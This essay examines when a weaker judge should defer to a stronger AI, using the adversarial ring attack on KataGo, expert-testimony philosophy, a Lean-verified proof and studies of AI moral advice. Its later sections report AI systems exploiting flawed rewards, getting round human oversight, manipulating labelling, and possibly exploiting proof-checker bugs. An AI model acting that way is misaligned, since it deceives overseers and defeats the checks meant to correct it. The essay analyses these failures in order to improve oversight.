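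These experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary puzzles, and a pupil can score high on that measure while having a serious blind spot. Suppose a teacher is right in 80% of ordinary positions, with its mistakes scattered at random, and wrong in every position with a large ring. The pupil can't predict the scattered mistakes, so it may learn to give the right answer in ordinary positions. But the mistakes about rings follow a pattern, which a pupil trained to match its teacher will learn. If one position in 1,000 has such a ring, the teacher's accuracy is 79.9% and the pupil's can reach 99.9%, which recovers more than 99% of the gap even though the pupil gets every position with a large ring wrong.

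*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points to the same weakness in language models. It found that a strong model gained more from a weak teacher when their knowledge differed, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The paper did not test chess or Go, but the Go engines' shared trouble with rings fits the pattern. This suggests that a judge should look for teachers and advisers who make different mistakes, even if they are weaker.

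## When a weaker judge should defer to a stronger player

When an engine plays a move that looks like a blunder, the judge often has nobody else to ask and must decide whether to trust the engine or their own opinion. The best-known argument for trusting the engine comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, who used chess to explain what it means to call something more intelligent than oneself. His argument is good for most positions, but how far it applies depends on how the position arose.

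### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that a weak player who believes Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster is predicting how a game between them will end, probably with a win for Kasparov. The weak player can't tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either one's next move, the weak player would look for the best move on the board, and so would make the same guess for both. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can still expect to arrive, as long as the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

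Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* extends the argument to strange moves. Suppose Yudkowsky writes down how likely Kasparov is to play each possible move, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky would make the same prediction about the computer as about Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. A move that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

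A reader's comment under the essay points out that an opponent who plays at random also makes surprising moves, and that each one makes you more confident of beating them. How a judge should interpret a surprising move therefore depends on what the judge already knows about the player.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. This means you can't tell in which direction the agent's estimates are wrong, and you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. The agent may still make mistakes. Share prices, for example, are often badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say beforehand whether they are too high or too low.

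The article says that anyone except a top grandmaster with hours to think should regard a modern chess program as efficient. Such a program "will not make any mistake that you can understand as a mistake." If it plays an unexpected move, either it is about to do very well or the move you expected was worse than it looked. But the article doesn't claim that chess programs are efficient relative to all humans, and it says that some of their apparent mistakes are real.

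*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, published on the website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, discusses how big the gap in skill has to be. A moderately stronger player will usually beat you but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. Deference makes sense only when the gap is so large that a bad-looking move should make you doubt your own analysis rather than the move.

### What a novice can learn from a track record

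Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert too. He considers five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, other experts' assessments of their competence, signs of bias, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

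Goldman argues that a novice can check experts' past answers even if the novice couldn't have answered the questions when they were asked, because a question can be too hard for a novice at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to answer. If someone's predictions of this kind keep turning out right, the novice can conclude that this person has special knowledge, even without understanding it.

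Games are well suited to testing a stronger player's forecasts. A novice can't tell who is winning at move 100 but can read the final score. By comparing an engine's forecasts with final scores, the novice can learn that the forecasts are reliable, though not that any particular move was right.

Goldman is more cautious about counting how many experts agree. Suppose expert X believes something and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement is additional evidence only if

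P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the agreement is no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees only 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right.

Two engines with the same blind spot can make overlapping mistakes even if neither copied the other. When KataGo evaluates a ring of stones as safe, Leela Zero may be almost as likely to agree when KataGo is wrong as when it is right. In ordinary positions their mistakes probably overlap less, so a second opinion is more informative.

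In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if people are good at choosing whom to follow, because a large following would then be some evidence that the leader is reliable. That exception wouldn't apply to engines, since Leela Zero did not choose to follow KataGo.

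### How often an objection is right

Some invented numbers show when deference makes sense. Suppose an engine makes an error on 1% of its moves. A human expert flags 90% of the errors as mistakes, but also flags 10% of the good moves. In 1,000 moves, there are 10 errors, of which the expert flags 9, and 990 good moves, of which the expert flags 99. Only 9 of the 108 flags are right:

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

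The expert is a fairly good judge, but most of the flags are false alarms because the player makes far more good moves than errors. In this case the expert should usually defer. If the player were only moderately strong and made errors on 15% of moves, about 61% of the same expert's flags would be right.

Now suppose an opponent steers the game so that half the positions are ones the engine misjudges. In 1,000 moves, the expert flags 450 of the 500 errors and 50 of the 500 good moves:

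450 / (450 + 50) = 90%

The expert's skill and the engine haven't changed, but the expert should now trust the flags. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so it is more likely right than wrong whenever the engine errs in more than 10% of such positions.

The expert often won't know whether the opponent is steering the game. If the chance of steering is 10%, the engine's overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, and about 36% of flags are right. Flags become more likely right than wrong once the chance of steering is above roughly 18%. A judge can therefore have good reason to stop deferring while still thinking the opponent is probably playing normally.

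How much to trust an objection also depends on the judge's reasons for it. Suppose the expert objects only after working out a sequence of moves that ends in a capture, and so flags 1 good move in 1,000. Even if this method catches only 30% of the errors, about 75% of the flags will be right in ordinary play. An amateur who can show how some stones will be captured deserves more trust than a grandmaster who merely dislikes how a move looks.

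These examples assume that steering the game doesn't affect the expert's judgment. An opponent who looks for positions that confuse the engine may also find ones that confuse people. If the expert flagged only 60% of the errors in the steered game and wrongly flagged 30% of the good moves, 67% of the flags would be right instead of 90%.

A stronger player's track record supports deferring to it in positions that arise in the same way as those in the record. The record is weaker evidence in positions chosen by someone looking for a failure, because the player's error rate there can be far higher than in the record.

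### Rings of stones as a test

The attack on KataGo is a real case of such steering. By Arbital's definition, the 2022 version of KataGo was not efficient relative to an amateur who knew about the attack. When a large ring was running out of liberties, the amateur could predict that KataGo would overestimate its chance of winning, and could often name a better move that saved the ring. The definition allows for occasional blunders, but this error was consistent and its direction was known in advance.

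Goldman's method gives the right answer here if the novice uses the right record. Over all games, KataGo's record is far better than any amateur's. In positions with an endangered ring, the amateur's is better, and a novice can verify this by watching whether the ring gets captured. But the novice has to recognise that the current position is one of these, which takes some knowledge of Go. A weak judge could also choose the category to fit the conclusion, since almost any of them could find a few positions where they happened to be right and the engine wrong. Kellin Pelrine's run of wins against a KataGo bot is much better evidence, because he set out to use one particular tactic and it kept working.

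The attack also shows that handicaps, another common way to compare players, measure general strength only if neither player is exploiting a flaw like this one. According to If Anyone Builds It, saying that Magnus Carlsen is better than you at chess can mean that he can beat you while starting with fewer pieces. By that standard, Pelrine is much stronger than KataGo, since he beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, while the world's top-ranked player receives two stones when playing against it.

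People can also go wrong by trusting the attacker's record. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that its author once thought it obvious that a program able to beat KataGo must be strong at Go in general, and that no human could do what the program did. Both beliefs were wrong, and the attacker's wins showed only that it could beat KataGo.

### Whether efficiency covers only ordinary play

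A defender of the efficiency argument can reply that it was always about ordinary play. Arbital's definition includes the words "within a domain", and its example is chess rather than Go. *If Anyone Builds It* says that you shouldn't expect to find better moves than Carlsen's "unaided", and people had help against KataGo, since they learned to attack its rings only after a program had found the tactic.

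The reply is a fair reading of the definition, but the point about being unaided applies to finding the flaw, not to judging a position that contains it. An amateur who sees a ring of stones in danger of capture doesn't need a computer to doubt KataGo's evaluation.

Limiting the argument to ordinary play also makes it less useful for its main purpose. Both Arbital and If Anyone Builds It use efficiency to answer people who imagine outsmarting a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Someone trying to outsmart an AI looks for positions where it fails, so anyone defending the argument needs a reason beyond the AI's good record in ordinary situations to think there would be no such positions to find.

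An Arbital article argues that if we can work out that a superintelligence will make a certain error, it should be able to follow the same reasoning and correct the error first. A reader's comment on the article turns this into a short proof. If an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and a superintelligence is always better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, then humans can't predict an error that it has left uncorrected. The proof is valid, but the second assumption contains most of the conclusion. KataGo doesn't satisfy that assumption even within Go. Beginners learn to count the liberties of a group, yet KataGo often lost its ring-shaped groups even with far more search than anyone would normally use. KataGo isn't a superintelligence, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that a program can be far better than people at a task without being better than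 them at predicting its own errors in that task.

The comparison with share prices has a similar gap. If Anyone Builds It explains that a trader who knows a share is too cheap will buy it, which pushes the price up until the opportunity has gone. A fixed program, though, doesn't change when an opponent exploits its error, so the same trick works in the next game. Self-play is closer to a market because training can correct a weakness that the opponent exploits, which is why Wang and colleagues expected it to have removed the easily discovered weaknesses. But self-play can't correct a weakness that both sides share, as with the rings.

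### How deference keeps flaws hidden

Deference can also prevent people from finding out when it is a mistake. In its report on the 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, 羊城晚报 says that opponents assume an engine has an answer ready when it leaves a weak group undefended, so strong human players who want to keep their handicap lead can only try to avoid fights. The deciding game fits this description, since according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), there was no fierce fighting in the middle of the game and the players mainly competed for territory.

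This was a sensible way to play with a two-stone lead and 250 million won and a car at stake. But if an engine leaves a group undefended by mistake, an opponent who declines to attack it will never find out. The game then counts as one more in which the engine's judgment seemed sound, and the next opponent has slightly more reason to leave such groups alone. Nothing suggests that KataGo made this mistake against Shin, but the match was a poor test of whether it makes such mistakes.

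Shin's account of the second game shows how hard it can be to tell excessive deference from realism. 羊城晚报 quotes him as saying that at one point he thought he was going to lose, although the reported computer estimates never put his chances below 89%. He may have been too pessimistic because of who he was playing, or he may have judged his own chances correctly, since the estimates assume that an engine will play out the rest of the game.

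It is unclear how far deference explains why nobody exploited KataGo's trouble with rings sooner. Much of the reason must be that large rings are rare. But a user who came across one in danger would have seen KataGo reporting a 99% chance of winning, and could reasonably have assumed that the ring had some hidden defence. Nobody has asked users whether this happened to them.

The researchers who found the flaw took the opposite attitude. They took it for granted that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. One of them, Michael Dennis, had constructed a position that KataGo handled badly, and this inspired the project.

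A judge can defer about which move to play and still record every objection. In the invented example, the expert would raise 1,080 flags in 10,000 moves of ordinary play, and 90 of them would be right. An expert who always deferred without recording the flags would make the better bet each time but lose all 90 discoveries. Suppose the 90 errors all come from one kind of position, while the 990 false alarms are spread evenly over 100 kinds, including that one. The record would contain about 100 flags for the kind with the errors and about 10 for each of the others. The expert would know where to look, even though each flag on its own was probably wrong.

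Such a cluster might instead mean that the humans have a blind spot. Before 2016, most professionals would have objected repeatedly to AlphaGo's early corner invasions, and many of them now play such invasions themselves. The list therefore shows only which positions to test. A player can test one by taking the side of the engine's opponent and playing the position out, which carries little risk outside a match. If the engine rates its ring as safe and an amateur captures it, the engine was wrong. A failed attack proves much less, because the amateur may have played it badly.

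## What changes when there is no final score, as in moral judgement

An amateur who doubts KataGo's confidence that a ring of stones is safe can attack the ring and see whether it is captured. Suppose instead that a patient who understands his situation refuses an operation that would probably save his life, and his doctor asks an AI system whether to accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. If the answer seems wrong to her, she can't find out who was right by playing on, as the amateur can.

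Fixed rules, an agreed result, easy repetition and an opponent who looks for errors all help a judge assess play in a game. A judge has some of the same help with computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and much less with conflicts between values.

| | Go and chess | A computer-checked proof | A conflict between values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Complete and written down | A formal language and a few axioms | People disagree about the principles and their weights |
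| Agreed result | Win, loss or draw | A program accepts or rejects the proof | None |
| Cheap repetition | Millions of games | Anyone can rerun the check | Easy for written cases, impossible for real ones |
| Opponent who seeks errors | Wins by finding them | People search for bugs in the checking programs | Critics, but no rule for when one has won |

Go players can disagree about rules too, as they did over KataGo's early passes, but each rule set was complete and determined a winner. Ethics is far from having such rules. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx, which a medical ethicist trained on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), and then said which response was right. The program searched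 for a rule that explained all her answers. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks, but the program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A perfect score on new cases would show only that it had learned one person's opinions.

The outcome of a real case doesn't show whether the decision was right either. If the doctor accepts the refusal and the patient dies, she may still have been right, and nobody can see what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. She can put a written version of the case to the system a thousand times, but she will only get more verdicts, with no results to check them against.

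The same difficulty affects comparisons between versions of a system. KataGo's developers can test a new network by having it play the old one. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian between two versions, giving more weight to the total good and less to individual rights. No match between the two versions could show whether the newer model reasoned better or favoured whatever is easiest to add up.

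### A proof that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians can accept a result without following its proof if a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language designed for such checks. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

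The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written programs then checked the logic. One of them took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities end the certificate by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, so they accepted the proof before they understood it.

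People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A two-line version in Lean looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, which in about 38 cases did not state the paper's main theorem. Some statements are very hard to check. One that classifies an important family of algebraic objects depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

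In ethics, this remaining task is most of the problem. A philosopher could write a moral argument in Lean, with "a competent adult may refuse any treatment" as an axiom, and the computer would confirm that it follows that a doctor must accept such a refusal. But a doctor who found that conclusion unacceptable could reject the axiom. The Riemann proof relies on three standard axioms that mathematicians accept, but there is no such list of accepted axioms for values.

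Even a proof checker can have bugs that a thorough search would find. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checking programs during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof would exploit a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner hadn't seen an AI do this without being told to, but he built a checker and formally proved that it can't accept a false proof. Nobody could give a similar guarantee for a judge of moral verdicts without first defining a correct verdict.

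### The argument from the easier case

If developers can't make a program robust in Go, they will probably find it harder to do so where there is no score. Tseng and colleagues conclude this from their failed attempts to defend KataGo, and they give several reasons why Go is the easier case. Go programs are far better than people in ordinary play, whereas language models in 2024 struggled to surpass people. (That contrast is weaker now that AI systems write proofs like the one Alpöge released.) An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, but someone attacking a language model can type anything. The defenders also had a clear first target, because the ring attack is easy to explain to a novice.

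Go involves no basic conflict between playing well and playing safely. A perfect move guarantees the best result whether the opponent plays honestly or tries to trick the player. An adviser may face such a conflict, because refusing to discuss lethal doses of a drug protects some people but fails a nurse who needs the information.

The argument is a good reason for concern, but it isn't conclusive, because Go is harder than moral judgement in some ways. KataGo's attacker had practised against a frozen program and steered games towards rings, which seldom arise by themselves, whereas a doctor with an honest question isn't steering the system towards its worst cases. KataGo also has to choose a move every time, and one bad move can lose the game. A moral adviser can say that it is unsure or suggest asking a colleague, and several answers may be acceptable.

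This objection is strong for a single hospital but weaker for a system with millions of users. If a blind spot affected one question in 10,000, a service that answered 100 million questions a day would give 10,000 bad answers a day even if nobody attacked it. Some users would also have a motive to look for a particular verdict. For example, a relative might want the system to agree that the patient is confused.

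Another objection is that language models learn from much broader data than KataGo, which had only its own games and could not have rings explained to it in words. A language model has read people's arguments about principles and strange cases, which resemble the explanation that lets a novice understand a ring. That probably helps, but it has not made the models reliable. Tseng and colleagues note that language models, too, fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

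Models trained on human writing may also learn human errors, and broad data can't correct an error that most of the writers share. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. These models are several generations old, so current systems may do better or have different biases.

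### How training searches for a judge's mistakes

A moral adviser may face something like KataGo's attacker even if all its users are honest. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including bad answers that it overrates, so training becomes an unintended search for the reward model's errors.

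Choosing among finished answers has the same effect. Suppose a system drafts *n* answers and a judge picks the best. One draft in 1,000 is a bad answer that the judge rates above every good one. The chance of choosing a bad answer is

1 − 0.999^n

which is 0.1% for one draft, about 1% for ten, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The judge makes this mistake on only 0.1% of drafts throughout, so a test on typical drafts would make it look excellent. But the more drafts it has to choose from, the more likely its choice is to be one of its mistakes.

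Dharna and colleagues collected several cases of systems exploiting a flawed reward. One program sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to appear successful, others got around human oversight in object-handling tasks, and some language models manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better. In their view, models trained on internet text still have the problem and can make it worse. These are anecdotes that people remembered because they were surprising. They show that such exploitation happens, but not how often, either in general or in moral advice.

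We also have reason to doubt AI judges even when no model has been trained to score well with them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in 2025 that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A panel of such judges might therefore agree on a verdict because they share an error.

Developers can limit the damage by continuing to collect human ratings. If a system starts to exploit the reward model, people will give the new answers low ratings, and developers can retrain the reward model, much as David Wu added new kinds of ring to KataGo's training. Fixing such exploits may then take little more than extra ratings. But this works only if people can recognise a bad answer. If a verdict is too complicated for the raters, or they disagree about it, their ratings won't correct the error.

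### Approval of AI moral advice

A system could also exploit the tendencies of human raters, and studies of AI moral advice have identified some of them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them that GPT-4 had written some. The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than the human ones. However, the human answers came from undergraduates, and the study used only ten pairs of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to the model's style.

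Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a stronger human opponent for GPT-4o, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". In their experiment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead. The raters were recruited online, according to Scientific American, so they may have missed faults that a specialist would notice.

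Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from the same column. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style. Members of the public, business students and a specialist panel of academics and clergy rated the advice without knowing who had written it. Their ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and Appiah. When raters had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

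The specialists chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in that comparison. Given the reported margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The result suggests that these specialists didn't find GPT-4's advice obviously worse than Appiah's, but it can't show which was better.

A larger panel would narrow that range, but it would still measure approval. Spectators would have given Move 37 a low score when AlphaGo played it, and they revised their opinion partly because AlphaGo won. If raters share a mistake about a moral question, they will give higher ratings to advice that repeats it, and no later result will correct them. Maximilian Maier, who helped compare models with people on the 22 dilemmas, warns in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models' compelling answers do "not mean that their advice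 is actually more sound."

Approval also depends on things that can't affect whether a verdict is right. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, 53.2% preferred Appiah's advice when they knew who had written each piece, and 46.3% when they didn't. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that people agreed less with a judgment if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Participants based their guesses about who had written it partly on length, typing errors and the use of "I". The study used models from the GPT-3.5 family, but the bias it measured was in the readers. A system trained to win agreement could therefore gain by sounding more human, without improving its verdicts.

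A track record is the best reason to trust a game engine, but it seems to matter little when people take moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had people talk to a language model that gave either sensible or inappropriate advice at first. The quality of this early advice made no difference to how far the model's later advice changed their minds about everyday dilemmas. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The participants apparently accepted each piece of advice if it seemed good enough. They may be more careful with life-and-death decisions, but a judge who works this way would catch only glaring mistakes.

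### What a judge can still test

A judge can start by separating the factual parts of a verdict from the moral ones. If the system advises the doctor to keep trying because most patients who refuse this operation later regret it, a hospital can check whether that is true. Over many cases, such checks can give the system a track record like an engine's. But a good record on forecasts is no evidence that the system weighs regret against freedom of choice correctly.

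The attack on KataGo suggests testing moral judgement with easy cases in unusual combinations. Every novice learns about liberties and captures, and KataGo failed only when they came together in a large loop. A judge could begin with a question that has an obvious answer, such as whether a surgeon may lie to a patient to sell a needless operation, and then add details that shouldn't change the answer. For example, the surgeon could be famous, the hospital short of money, or the patient rude. If the system then approves of the lie, it has made a mistake that nearly everyone can recognise.

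Ten such details, each present or absent, give 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the case. Six well-chosen versions cover all four combinations of present and absent for every pair of details. But if the system fails only when five particular details are all present, it fails in one version in 32, and those six would probably miss it. A judge could run all 1,024 versions, but 30 details would give more than a billion. The judge would then need a program that searches for failures, like the one the researchers used in Go.

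Consistency checks can reveal errors even when there is no agreed answer. According to PsyPost, the models that Maier and colleagues tested had a yes–no bias, so their advice could depend on how a question was worded. If the doctor can only accept the refusal or keep trying, and a system answers "no" when she asks about each, at least one answer is wrong. But a system that always sided with doctors would pass this check.

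She can also compare the verdict with her firmest moral convictions. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "considered judgements" for moral judgements that people make calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. If a system's principle implies that a hospital may kill one healthy visitor to supply organs for five patients, most people would count this against the principle. They would be testing the system against their conviction that the killing is wrong, much as a chess player tests an engine against a known answer from a tablebase.

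Unlike a tablebase, a firm moral conviction can be wrong. Many people were once sure that slavery was acceptable. A judge who rejects an AI's verdict may be right, like the amateur who sees that the ring is dying, or wrong, like the commentators who took Move 37 for a mistake. The rest of the game helped to tell these situations apart in Go, but a moral judge has to rely on weaker signs. A conviction deserves more trust if it survives learning the facts and hearing the best case against it. It also helps if people with very different outlooks share it, since they are less likely to be making the same mistake. Deferring to an engine requires a good record in positions that arose in the same way. An AI can't build such a record for the moral part of its verdicts, because there is no score to check them against.

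### If there is no moral truth to miss

Calling a moral verdict a mistake seems to assume that moral questions have correct answers. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, and that nobody had yet examined this assumption in light of the wider debate about moral knowledge.

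For a moral realist, a moral question is like the question of whether a move on the full Go board is an error, because both have answers that nobody can look up. A blind spot is then a class of cases that a system gets wrong, and all of humanity could share that blind spot. Go players can test a program on boards small enough to solve, but ethics has no small version with a solution that everyone accepts.

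An anti-realist can't define a blind spot this way but can still use the idea. On one version of the view, a verdict is wrong for a group of people if they would reject it by their own standards once they knew the facts and had thought it through. Suppose the system describes the patient as confused, and the doctor therefore follows its advice to override his refusal. If she would withdraw her agreement on learning that he was lucid, the advice was wrong by her own standards. A blind spot is then a class of cases in which the system reliably gives advice that is wrong in this sense. A cruder anti-realism, on which whatever a person now believes is right for that person, would rule out such errors, but it would also mean that nobody could have a reason to reconsider.

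Under the more careful version, one group's blind spot could be another's correct answer, because two groups may reject different verdicts after reflection. The system could also influence the reflection itself. If people discuss their values with it for years, it may change the standards they would have used to detect its errors. They would then be using the altered standards to decide whether the change was moral growth or manipulation. KataGo has no such influence over the rules of Go, which require captured stones to be removed however confident it is.

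A judge can use the same tests on either view. The two views differ most over a strange verdict that everyone still rejects after learning the facts and thinking hard about it. A realist has to allow that the verdict may be right, as Move 37 was before the commentators understood it. For this kind of anti-realist, the verdict is wrong, because there is nothing more those people could have missed.
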